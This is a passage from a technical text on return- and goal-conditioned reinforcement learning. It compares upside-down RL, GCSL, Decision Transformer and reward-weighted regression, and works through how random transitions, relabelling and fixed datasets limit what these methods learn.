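The weight $w(h',g')$ is the share of length-$h$ segments from $s$ that started under the command $(h',g')$. The last factor is the chance of reaching $g$ if the agent takes $a$ and then keeps pursuing $(h',g')$. The old horizon $h'$ can't be shorter than $h$, because the segment must fit in the episode.

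Some algorithms train on only some of the segments. Štrupl and colleagues showed that this changes only the range of the sum.

| Segments | Old commands in the sum | Segments in a 10-step episode |
|---|---|---|
| All | Every goal, with any horizon of at least $h$ | 55 |
| Trailing | Every goal, with horizon exactly $h$ | 10 |
| Diagonal | Only $(h,g)$ itself | 10 if the episode fulfilled its command, otherwise 0 |

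With all segments, the update for "reach the door in one step" also uses actions that the agent took when it had more time. Suppose a robot always starts in the same place and never returns to it. If it sprints, it is at the door after one step in 90% of attempts and always past the door after two. If it strolls, it is at the door after one step in 30% of attempts and always at the door after two. Half the commands allow one step and half allow two, and the robot already has the best policy, which is to sprint when it has one step and stroll when it has two.

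Half of the one-step segments then begin with a stroll. Of the segments that end at the door after one step, $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 75\%$ begin with a sprint. The new policy for the one-step command therefore sprints only 75% of the time, and its success rate falls from 90% to 75%. With trailing segments, the policy for the one-step command learns only from actions taken with one step left, so the robot keeps sprinting.

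Trailing segments still mix goals. This is the averaging described in the section on GCSL, where a policy that had been perfect for goal 2 began to choose the action for goal 1. The continuation is also a mixture, because in the last factor the agent keeps pursuing its old goal. An action that would be a good start towards $g$ gets little credit if the agent usually took it while pursuing another goal.

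*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* writes the sum as a product:

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) \;\propto\; \bar\pi(a \mid s,h)\;\bar Q_g(s,h,a)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the old policy averaged over the old commands, and $\bar Q_g$ is the overall chance that a segment starting with $a$ reaches $g$. This has the same form as RWR, but neither factor describes how the agent behaves when pursuing $g$. Eysenbach and colleagues independently derived the same split, with a discounted future instead of an explicit horizon.

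### When the update becomes reward-weighted regression

With diagonal segments, only the term for $(h,g)$ is left in the sum. Its weight is the same for every action and cancels, and the last factor is the action value, so

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) = \pi_n(a \mid s,h,g)\,\frac{Q^{\pi_n}((s,h,g),a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s,h,g)}$$

This is exactly RWR on the command-extended problem. It is also success conditioning, where success means fulfilling the command. Brun and Sun's convergence theorem, which allows rewards of zero, therefore applies for commands that the first policy sometimes fulfils.

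The drawback is that the learner discards every episode that missed its command, as success conditioning does. Hindsight relabelling was meant to use these failures, but it does so by mixing in actions that the agent took while following other commands.

The mixing also disappears if the agent always receives the same command (see the section on GCSL). Eysenbach and colleagues used this fact to derive RWR from relabelled imitation. Suppose every state has a reward $r(s)$ between 0 and 1. The learner labels each state "high" with probability $r(s)$ and "low" otherwise, and always commands the agent to reach "high". The discounted chance that a later state has the label "high" is proportional to the action value for $r$, so fitting the policy for "high" is the RWR update. The records labelled "low" train a separate policy that the agent never uses. The random labels play the same role as the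 imaginary "success" event in Dayan and Hinton's derivation.

### Where each method fits

| Method | Segments | Goal | Horizon as an input | Rounds | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWR on the extended problem | Diagonal | Any | Yes | Many | None |
| Upside-Down RL | All in the general definition, trailing in the experiments | Return | Yes | Many | None |
| GCSL | All | State | Yes in the formal algorithm, no in the main experiments | Many | None |
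| Decision Transformer | Trailing | Return | Through the time step | One, on fixed data | None |
| Online Decision Transformer | Trailing | Return | Through the time step | One on fixed data, then many | Entropy floor |

Štrupl and colleagues describe GCSL as a slightly restricted version of eUDRL that has a fixed horizon and leaves the horizon out of the command. This doesn't quite match the original paper by Ghosh and colleagues, whose formal algorithm includes the horizon as an input. That algorithm is the update on all segments, with states as goals. Only the episode length is fixed, so a longer old horizon $h'$ means that the agent visited $s$ earlier in the episode. The simplified version in the proofs, which uses only the final state as a label, is the update on trailing segments.

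The version without the horizon input still trains on segments of every length. Its ideal fit is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,g) = \sum_h P(h \mid s,g)\;\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g)$$

where $P(h \mid s,g)$ is the share of length $h$ among the training segments that lead from $s$ to $g$. So the horizon is averaged out rather than fixed. In the door example, the robot could no longer distinguish between one-step and two-step commands. This version also acts greedily when it collects data, so the $\pi_n$ in the update is a greedy version of the fitted policy. If GCSL trained only on its latest data, any action that didn't rank first for some goal would disappear. GCSL avoids this by keeping its earlier data.

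Decision Transformer performs a single round of this iteration, and the old policy is the one that collected the dataset. If that policy took no commands, there are no commands to average over, and the update is the Bayes formula from the background section. Averaging over commands matters only once the agent collects data under its own commands.

Fitting Online Decision Transformer into the framework takes more work. Štrupl and colleagues assume that every episode has the same length, so that the time step determines the remaining horizon. They combine the last $K$ states into one state and add the rewards collected so far. In place of the entropy floor, they mix each updated policy with a small share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random actions:

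$$\pi_{n+1} \;\leftarrow\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{n+1} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{number of actions}}$$

With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, mixing gives every action a probability of at least 2.5% in every state. But the entropy floor constrains only an average over the window, and can stop having any effect. In one Hopper run by Zheng and colleagues, the entropy stayed above the floor and the weight on the entropy term fell to zero, so training became ordinary maximum likelihood.

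Adding the collected reward to the state also changes the update slightly. An Upside-Down RL agent with 7 still to collect acts the same way whether it has already collected 3 or 30, so its learner pools both cases, which are separate states in the extended problem. Štrupl and colleagues treat the extra input as noise that disappears with unlimited data, but from the second round on it can also change which old commands enter the average.

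For Online Decision Transformer, only one old goal appears in the sum, because the agent always requests the same return. The new policy for every return is therefore a reweighted version of the one policy that collected the data. Zheng and colleagues similarly observed that the loss matches the policies for all achieved returns to the single exploration policy. This is consistent with their finding that the policy became much less sensitive to the requested return during online training.

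### Reward-weighted regression as a mixture of requests

Diagonal eUDRL matches RWR on the 0/1 reward of the extended problem. With returns as goals, the diagonal update makes the agent better at earning exactly the return it was asked for, but this doesn't necessarily maximise return. In the ten-episode log from the background section, always gambling is the best way to get exactly 3, but RWR on the returns themselves converges to the safe action, which earns more on average.

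The two are still closely related. Let $P(g \mid s)$ be the probability of earning a return of $g$ from $s$ under the old policy, and suppose that returns are never negative. The action value is the average return, $Q(s,a) = \sum_g g\,P(g \mid s,a)$, so the RWR update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \sum_g \frac{g}{V(s)}\;\pi(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a)$$

By Bayes' rule, which Wachi and colleagues also state for continuous returns, $\pi(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a) = P(g \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,g)$. Substituting this gives

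$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \sum_g \frac{g\,P(g \mid s)}{V(s)}\;\pi(a \mid s,g)$$

The weights sum to 1 because $V(s) = \sum_g g\,P(g \mid s)$. So RWR behaves like a return-conditioned policy whose target return is drawn at random, with probability proportional to the return times how often it occurs from $s$.

In the ten-episode log, $V = 0.8$. A return of 1 has probability 0.5, so its weight is $0.5/0.8 = 5/8$. A return of 3 has probability 0.1, so its weight is $(3 \times 0.1)/0.8 = 3/8$. A return of 0 has no weight. The policy conditioned on 1 always plays safe and the policy conditioned on 3 always gambles, so the mixture plays safe 62.5% of the time, which matches the earlier calculation.

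The same derivation shows that fitting a policy with any weight $f(G)$ on the return gives a mixture of return-conditioned policies, with mixture weights proportional to $f(g)\,P(g \mid s)$. We can therefore compare the methods by the returns they implicitly condition on.

| Fit to the ten episodes | Requests 0 | Requests 1 | Requests 3 | Probability of safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
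| Weighted by return | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Imitating returns of at least 1 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Weighted by $e^G$ | 11% | 36% | 53% | 36% |
| Conditioned on 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

This suggests a way to run RWR with an Upside-Down RL network. In each state, the agent draws a request with probability $g\,P(g \mid s)/V(s)$ and acts on it. The learner then relabels the trailing segments and refits. If every fit is exact, each round is an RWR update on the return, even though the regression has no weights. But the learner also has to estimate the distribution of returns in each state. Ordinary RWR needs neither this distribution nor its mean, the value function, because it uses the observed returns as weights.

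*Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) describes a Decision Transformer that works in a similar way. The network learns to predict both returns and actions. At each step it predicts the distribution of returns, picks an optimistic value from it, and chooses an action conditioned on that value. This method differs from RWR in how strongly it favours high returns.

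Choosing the request in every state is important. Upside-Down RL and Decision Transformer choose a request once and subtract the rewards as they arrive. Suppose the agent draws its first request with the RWR weights and then reaches state $s$, having collected $z$, through deterministic transitions. The weight on a remaining return $g$ is now proportional to $(z+g)\,P(g \mid s)$, and the agent acts according to

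$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{z + Q(s,a)}{z + V(s)}$$

This has the same effect as adding a constant $z$ to every return, which slows learning down, as the section on RWR explained.

### What the common form leaves out

The eUDRL update is defined for a finite environment with unlimited data, a policy that can take any form, and a fixed distribution of starting commands. The published algorithms differ from it in several ways that affect what they learn.

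Replay buffers are one departure from the theory, which assumes that all the training data come from the latest policy. GCSL keeps every trajectory, so after $n$ rounds of equal size the latest policy has supplied only $1/n$ of the data. Online Decision Transformer's buffer holds 1,000 trajectories for the locomotion tasks, and each round replaces one. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 200,000 steps of online training replace about 200 of them. Most of the training data at the end would still be offline data, which the agent did not generate by following commands.

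Upside-Down RL also changes its commands during training. It bases them on the best episodes so far, so the weights $w(h',g')$ shift towards higher returns from round to round. Štrupl and colleagues keep these weights fixed.

Limited data cause a more basic problem when returns are continuous, because almost every segment has a unique return. For a requested return, an exact fit to a finite dataset would either have no matching record or copy the action from a single one. The network has to pool records with similar returns, and the theory doesn't describe how it does so.

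Online Decision Transformer relies heavily on this generalisation. On Hopper the agent explores with a requested return of 7,200, twice an expert's return. If no trajectory ever earns that much, the exact update is undefined for that command, and under the convention of Štrupl and colleagues the agent would keep exploring with uniformly random actions. In practice, the pretrained network's response levels off, so a very high request produces much the same actions as the highest returns in its data.

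The loss function can also differ. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues used squared error, so the network learns only the mean of the distribution in the eUDRL formula, as in the background section's example of drivers swerving around an obstacle.

History inputs have a less obvious effect, which is probably helpful. The theory allows for them by treating the last $K$ steps as one large state. These steps can help identify which policy produced offline data, and they can also reveal which command an online agent was following. For example, an agent that has been heading left for ten steps was probably pursuing a goal on the left. The average over old commands then covers fewer of them. At test time, the recent steps come from an agent pursuing $g$, so the network relies mainly on records of agents that were pursuing something similar. This moves the trailing update towards the diagonal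 one, except on the first step of an episode, when there is no history.

### Prioritised replay

The theory also leaves out the prioritised buffer that Srivastava and colleagues use, which keeps only the highest-return episodes. Their method bases its commands on the best of these. Štrupl and colleagues describe one kind of task where such a buffer helps and another where it hurts.

Upside-Down RL turns into RWR if the return can only be 0 or 1 and the learner uses trailing segments. The buffer gradually fills with episodes that returned 1, so every command becomes a request for a return of 1. New episodes enter the buffer only if they fulfil that request, which makes their segments diagonal.

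This argument requires newer successful episodes to replace older ones in the buffer. Successful episodes all have the same return, so without this rule the buffer stops changing once it is full. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, successes from random warm-up episodes use the better action 75% of the time, and a buffer that never replaced them would keep the policy at 75%. Replacing them lets the policy keep improving. The match also requires episodes of fixed length, because a segment is diagonal only if the episode ends exactly when the commanded horizon runs out.

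Prioritised replay does harm if high returns are rare even under the best policy, moderate returns are easy to get, and attempts at a high return often end badly. The buffer in effect sets a threshold for success that rises over time, and the harm begins once only the risky actions can pass it, as in Russo's simulation.

Starting from the ten-episode log, this can become permanent. Suppose the buffer holds six episodes, initially the lucky gamble and the five safe episodes. The best return is 3, so the agent requests 3 and always gambles, and its average return falls from 0.8 to 0.6. On average, one in every five gambles returns 3 and pushes a safe episode out of the buffer, so after about 25 gambles no safe episodes are left. Requesting 1 would have fixed the problem at the start, but the buffer no longer contains any episodes that returned 1.

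## What random transitions do to the shared iteration

If the environment is deterministic, the shared iteration, eUDRL, finds the best policy after a single round. If transitions are random, it can settle on a worse policy, even when it starts from the best one. One reason is that relabelling mixes actions that the agent took for different goals, and the refit can't separate them. With returns as goals, relabelling also credits actions with outcomes that came from luck.

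### Optimal after one round

Suppose the environment is deterministic and the first policy gives every action a positive probability under every command. Take a state $s$ and a command to reach goal $g$ in $h$ steps. The learner can learn this command if the agent sometimes faces it in $s$ and the data contain a segment of length $h$ from $s$ to $g$. Štrupl and colleagues proved that the next policy fulfils every such command with certainty. The proof has four steps:

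1. The exact fit gives action $a$ a positive probability only if some recorded segment starts in $s$ with $a$ and ends at $g$ after $h$ steps.
2. Chance played no part in that segment, so repeating its actions always leads from $s$ to $g$. Action $a$ can therefore fulfil the command with certainty, and no action can do better.
3. After taking $a$, the agent is in the segment's second state with $h-1$ steps left. The rest of the segment is a record of how to get from there to $g$ in $h-1$ steps, so the new policy again has a matching record and again picks an action from which $g$ is reachable.
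4. Repeating this for $h$ steps brings the agent to $g$.

Averaging over old commands does not make the policy suboptimal here, because the update multiplies the average policy by the chance that each action leads to $g$, and this chance is zero for every useless action. The averaging only changes how the policy divides its probability among optimal actions. In later rounds, useless actions still have zero probability and optimal ones still have positive probability, so the policy remains optimal. The same proof works for trailing and diagonal segments.

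If no sequence of $h$ actions leads from $s$ to $g$, the command has no matching records, but no policy could fulfill it. "Optimal" refers only to fulfilling the command, so when the goals are returns, the user still has to request the highest possible return.

### Two states and two goals

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* shows how this result fails in a small random environment. The agent starts in state 0, takes action 0 or 1, and ends in state 0 or 1. Each state is the goal in half of the episodes. Each action leads to the state of the same number with probability $\alpha = 0.6$ and to the other state with probability 0.4. (The paper misprints the probabilities for action 0, which don't sum to 1, but its calculations use these values.) The best policy picks the action that matches the goal and succeeds 60% of the time.

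Suppose the agent starts with this policy. The two goals are equally common, so the first batch contains both actions equally often. Of all the episodes, $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ reach state 1 through action 1, and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$ reach it through action 0. The relabelled fit for goal 1 therefore chooses action 1 with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, and its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

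By symmetry, the same happens for goal 0. The next batch also contains both actions equally often, so the next fit gives the same policy and the agent stays at 0.52. A uniformly random first policy also reaches 0.52 after one round, up from 0.5. In simulations with 10,000 episodes per round, the results after the first round varied only by sampling noise. A replay buffer wouldn't help, since the older batches have the same balance of actions.

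The word "diverge" in the paper's title can be misleading, because the policies do converge. It means that they fail to reach the optimum.

If the learner instead keeps only diagonal segments, which here means episodes that reached the goal the agent was pursuing, the update is RWR. Each round then multiplies the odds of the right action by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The table starts from the uniformly random policy.

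| Round | Relabelled: right action | Relabelled: success | Diagonal: right action | Diagonal: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.52 | 60% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.52 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.52 | 77% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.52 | 98% | 0.60 |

The first round is the same for both versions because the random policy ignores its goal. From the second round on, the relabelled data for goal 1 include actions that the agent chose because it was pursuing goal 0. The diagonal version avoids this by discarding between 40% and 50% of its episodes. The normalised method of Eysenbach and colleagues, described in the section on GCSL, divides out the average policy instead. In this example it also multiplies the odds by 1.5 each round, and it uses every episode.

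### Why the refit can't undo the averaging

With one step left, the relabelled update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the old policy averaged over goals. Only the second factor depends on the goal. In a deterministic environment it is 0 or 1, which is enough to separate the goals completely. In the two-state example it is 0.6 or 0.4, which can change the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

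The paper turns this into a general result. Suppose that two goals have no best action in common, and that every action's chance of reaching each goal is at least $1/k$ of the best action's chance. The update can then raise the odds of the best actions for a goal by a factor of at most $k$, so the new policy is nearly optimal for a goal only if the average policy already chooses that goal's best actions almost every time. The average policy can't do this for both goals, because it must choose the best actions for at least one of them with probability at most $1/2$. For that goal, the new policy chooses the best actions with probability at most $k/(k+1)$. For $k = 1.5$ this limit is 60%, which the two-state example reaches.

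The result covers commands with one step left, where the chance of reaching a goal doesn't depend on later actions. Longer commands can also introduce the errors from mixed horizons and mixed continuations described in the previous section.

For any $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, the two-state agent ends up choosing the right action with probability $\alpha$, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by

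$$\alpha - \big(\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\big) = (2\alpha - 1)(1-\alpha)$$

The shortfall is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the actions make no difference, and at $\alpha = 1$, where the environment is deterministic. It is largest at $\alpha = 0.75$, where the agent succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. At $\alpha = 0.99$ it is about one percentage point.

### Environments that are almost deterministic

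Many benchmark tasks are close to deterministic, so it matters whether the loss always shrinks smoothly as the environment approaches a deterministic one, as it does in this example. Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2025 that it does for any fixed number of rounds. They measure the distance from a deterministic environment by a number $\delta$. If an action always leads to one particular state in the deterministic version, it leads elsewhere with a probability below $\delta/2$ in the noisy version. For any acceptable loss, a small enough $\delta$ keeps the goal-reaching objective within that loss of the optimum. However, the required $\delta$ may depend on the number of rounds.

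The objective can jump at environments that are already random, as in this example. An agent takes one step. Action A reaches place X with probability 0.6 and action B reaches it with probability 0.9. Each action otherwise leads to Z. Half of the commands are for X and half are for Y, which neither action can reach. The first policy picks each action with probability 0.5.

If we change the environment so that A very occasionally ends at Y instead of Z, the relabelled data for Y consist entirely of these accidents. After one round, the agent therefore always takes A when the command is Y, however rare the accidents are. If B causes the accidents instead, the agent always takes B under that command. In the second round, the fit for X includes the actions taken under both commands, so the policy for Y affects the policy for X.

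| Accidents that reach Y | Choice under command Y after round 1 | Probability of B under command X after round 2 | Success at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both equally often (by convention) | 65% | 0.79 |
| Only through A | Always A | 39% | 0.72 |
| Only through B | Always B | 86% | 0.86 |

These figures are the limits as accidents become arbitrarily rare, so an arbitrarily small change to the environment can move the success rate at X from 0.79 to 0.72 or 0.86.

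If A and B both reached X every time, B's probability under command X would still jump, from 50% without accidents to about 25% or 75% with them. But the success rate would stay close to 1, because both actions are equally good. Štrupl and colleagues proved more generally that, at deterministic environments, the policy can be discontinuous from the second round on, but only in how it divides its probability among optimal actions. The total probability of those actions changes continuously, and so does the objective. The policy does not jump in environments where every transition has a positive probability.

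### Running the loop for many rounds

Researchers don't know whether eUDRL always converges if it runs forever. Štrupl and colleagues therefore study the policies that the sequence keeps coming back to. Let $x_n$ be the probability that policy $n$ takes an optimal action under some command that it can learn. In the next fit, the optimal actions have a total weight of at least $c\,x_n$. The number $c$ combines the chance that an optimal action leads to the goal with the share of segments on which the agent was already pursuing that command. The other actions reach the goal only if some transition goes astray, so their total weight is at most $b = N\delta/2$, where $N$ is the longest horizon. Therefore

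$$x_{n+1} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,x_n}{c\,x_n + b} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + b/c}$$

Repeating this step makes the lower bound converge to $1 - b/c$ from any positive starting value. As the environment approaches determinism, $b$ goes to zero and the bound goes to 1.

The difficulty is that $c$ must not fall to zero as the policy changes, because the agent might stop visiting some states. The proof guarantees this in two special cases:

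- Every learnable combination of state and command can occur at the start of an episode.
- Every learnable command has only one optimal action in each state. The first policy must also give each optimal action more than a minimum probability, which shrinks to zero with $\delta$.

The two-state example satisfies both conditions. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the agent ends up choosing the right action 99% of the time, and both bounds guarantee about 98%. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it ends up choosing the right action 90% of the time, but the first bound guarantees only 75% and the second only 56%.

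With regularisation, the result needs neither condition. The agent takes a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions at random, which stands in for Online Decision Transformer's entropy floor. This keeps the agent visiting every relevant state, but it also prevents the policy from becoming optimal. If one of four actions is best and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes it at most 92.5% of the time. In a ten-step task where any wrong action means failure, the agent would succeed at most 46% of the time.

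The bounds are too loose to predict the loss in a realistic task. In a small grid world, the bound for the first special case weakened quickly once $\delta$ exceeded about $10^{-5}$, or one stray transition in 200,000. The regularised bound is weaker still, because it covers the case where the agent reaches a state only through random actions. In a ten-step task with four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is uninformative unless $\delta$ is below $10^{-18}$.

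Simulations give a better sense of typical behaviour. In a random walk on three positions, repeated rounds improved the objective when there was little noise and worsened it when there was a lot. In one case with $\delta = 0.25$, the objective rose sharply, peaked within roughly the first three rounds, and then slowly declined. Extra rounds in a noisy environment can therefore be harmful as well as wasteful.

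### When a high return comes from luck

Using returns as goals creates a problem even for a single fit to data from a policy that follows no commands. In the ten-episode log from the background section, requesting a return of 3 makes the fitted policy always gamble, but the user could avoid this by requesting 1.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example where no request works. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the data contain each action equally often. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble also returns 1 half of the time, but its losses are so large that it averages $-2.5$. The other gamble averages $-5$. Among the records with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the first gamble, so a policy conditioned on 1 earns

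$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

on average. Any other return in the data comes only from gambles. More data would not help, because these are the exact conditional probabilities.

If the agent could collect new data while always requesting 1, repeated rounds would solve this example. Success would mean earning exactly 1, and each round would double the odds of the safe action over the gamble, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. But a user would still have to know that 1 is the right request, and a learner with fixed data can't run these rounds.

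Paster and colleagues also derived a condition for when outcome conditioning is reliable. Let $\omega$ be an outcome that occurs in the data. With unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history, the agent achieves $\omega$ every time it is requested if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, \omega)$$

In other words, knowing the outcome must reveal nothing more about the environment's random events. The gambling example violates this condition because the gamble pays off in every record with a return of 1, but only half the time in reality. The two-state example violates it too, because action 0 always leads to state 1 in the records the learner labels with goal 1.

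An earlier draft of the theorem conditioned only on the latest state and action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (*Dichotomy of Control*, 2022) found a counterexample, and the corrected version uses the full history. In practice, policies without memory still worked well.

### Conditioning on the average instead

One remedy is to label each trajectory with the return that its behaviour earns on average. Schmidhuber's proposal for random environments was similar, but Paster and colleagues learn the labels from whole trajectories, with a method called ESPER:

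1. A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a group. It is rewarded for making the groups informative about the agent's actions, and penalised if knowing the group helps a second network predict the environment's next state.
2. A third network predicts the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average return, as Decision Transformer does with the actual return.

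The loss for the first step is

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

where $I$ is the group and the two coefficients set the balance. Without the first term, putting every trajectory in one group would satisfy the second. In the gambling example, the ideal groups correspond to the three actions, with average returns of 1, $-2.5$ and $-5$. A request for 1 then always produces the safe action.

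Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this example and on two games with fixed datasets. The first was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a nearly perfect player, and the other half from a player that only stacked pieces on the right, relying on that mistake. The second was a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The table shows each method's best average return over three seeds. The maximum possible return is 1.

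| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain. The paper's main table gives 0.8, but its text gives the highest return as about 0.2, and the same method scored 0.24 with a small network in place of the transformer. ESPER scored 0.99 with either network.

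ESPER also matched the requested return more closely. On 2048, it won 30% to 80% of games, depending on the return requested. Return conditioning never won more than about 60%, and training it on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference. In a separate test on the gambling task, the agents performed worse when their groups leaked information about the next state, as the theorem predicts.

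In a deterministic environment, the ideal ESPER puts each trajectory in its own group and becomes ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer averaged 62.7, a difference well within the variation between seeds on several of the datasets.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment's dynamics. Its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, which Paster and colleagues tuned separately for each task, and different runs can group trajectories differently. The method suits returns, which have a meaningful average, but may not suit goals such as images.

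*Dichotomy of Control* also separates the agent's choices from the environment's randomness. It conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future and constrains the summary to carry no information about random rewards and transitions. The paper reported much better results than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

Q-Align DT, described in the section on Decision Transformer, also relies on expected returns. Its published gains are on the D4RL benchmarks, which are nearly deterministic, so they don't show how well it works when transitions are random.

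Expected-return labels avoid crediting actions for luck, but the learner then has to estimate those expected returns with either a value function or a model of the environment's random transitions.

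## What a single fit to fixed data can learn

In a deterministic environment, the shared iteration finds the best policy after one round if the first policy tries every action and the data are unlimited. Fixed datasets rarely meet those conditions. A conditioned fit can then miss the best policy even in a deterministic environment, because the good behaviour may be spread over several trajectories.

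### Three runs

Suppose an agent starts in state A. Action x leads to a middle state M with no reward, and action y ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. At M, a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, and both end the episode. The dataset contains three runs.

| Start | Actions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | x, then bad | 0 |
| A | y | 0.5 |
| B, which also leads to M | to M, then good | 1 |

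The best policy from A takes x and then the good action, which earns 1. But the only returns recorded from A are 0 and 0.5. If the user requests 0.5, the fitted policy always picks y. If the user requests 0, it picks x and then the bad action. If the user requests 1, no record from A matches, so what the policy does depends on how the network generalises.

Q-learning solves this example because it learns from single transitions. The run from B shows that the good action at M is worth 1, so

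$$Q(A, x) = 0 + \max\big(Q(M, \text{good}),\, Q(M, \text{bad})\big) = \max(1, 0) = 1$$

This is more than the 0.5 for y, so the agent picks x and then the good action. Combining parts of different trajectories in this way is called stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

The dataset contains every action in both A and M, but no run from A combines x with the good action. The guarantee for deterministic environments assumes that one policy produced all the data and that its choice at M doesn't depend on where the episode started. Such a policy would sometimes take x and then the good action, so unlimited data would include that run. The three runs may have come from two different policies, one for each start, which would violate this assumption. They could also have come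 from a single policy that hasn't run enough episodes to produce the missing run. A uniformly random policy would produce it in a quarter of its episodes from A, but in a task with 50 steps and two actions per step, it would produce any particular sequence of actions about once in $10^{15}$ episodes.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) describes stitching as a form of combinatorial generalisation, in which the learner has seen the starting state and the goal separately in training but never together. The paper argues that supervised methods shouldn't be expected to stitch even with unlimited data and very large networks. It proposes adding artificial training examples that pair a state from one trajectory with a goal that another trajectory reached.

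### When return conditioning is near-optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a single return-conditioned fit can be trusted. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where $f(s)$ is the return requested in state $s$. There are three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, the old policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
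- **Near-determinism:** each action gives its usual reward and next state except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency:** the request falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Upside-Down RL and Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data and an exact fit, the expected return $J$ of the resulting policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

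In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves the return the user requests. If the user requests the best possible return and the data cover it, the policy is optimal. In the three-run example, the best possible return from A is 1, but the data do not cover it.

The proof also shows why the fit can't do better than its data. Write $f_t$ for the request at step $t$. In a deterministic environment, earning $f_t$ after action $a_t$ is the same event as earning $f_{t+1}$ from the next state. Multiplying the Bayes formula over all the steps of a trajectory therefore cancels everything except the first denominator:

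$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, f_t) = \prod_t \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{P(f_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})}{P(f_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\prod_t \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{P(f_1 \mid s_1)}$$

The fitted policy produces only trajectories that earn the requested return, in the same relative proportions as the old policy.

Conditioning on a rare return makes the bound much weaker, because accidents are overrepresented among the few matching records. With $H = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the bound exceeds 10, so it is uninformative.

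Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that comes close to the bound. An agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 in 99% of attempts, but the old policy takes it only 1% of the time. The second gives a reward of 1 in 1% of attempts, and the old policy takes it 99% of the time. Half of the records with a return of 1 come from each action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 has an expected return of 0.5, while the best policy has 0.99. The bound on the gap between the requested and achieved return is 0.525, and the actual gap is 0.5. Requesting 0, the only other return in the data, gives a worse policy.

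### How much data it takes

Return coverage can be tiny even if the environment is deterministic and the old policy tries every action. In another example from the paper, the agent first chooses between two loops. In the better loop, the right action earns 1 at each step, but the old policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse loop, the right action earns 0.5, and the old policy takes it half the time. A wrong action in either loop ends the rewards permanently.

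A return of $k$ takes $k$ right actions in a row in the better loop, with probability about $0.1^k$, or $2k$ in the worse loop, with probability about $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Requesting any return that both loops can produce therefore makes the worse loop the more likely one. To get the better loop, the user has to request a return above $H/2$, which only that loop can produce. With 20-step episodes, fewer than one in 10 billion recorded episodes has such a return. A value-based method only needs examples of the right action in each loop, which the old policy takes fairly often.

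With $N$ samples, the fitted policy $\hat\pi_f$ falls short of the ideal fit $\pi_f$ by at most the order of

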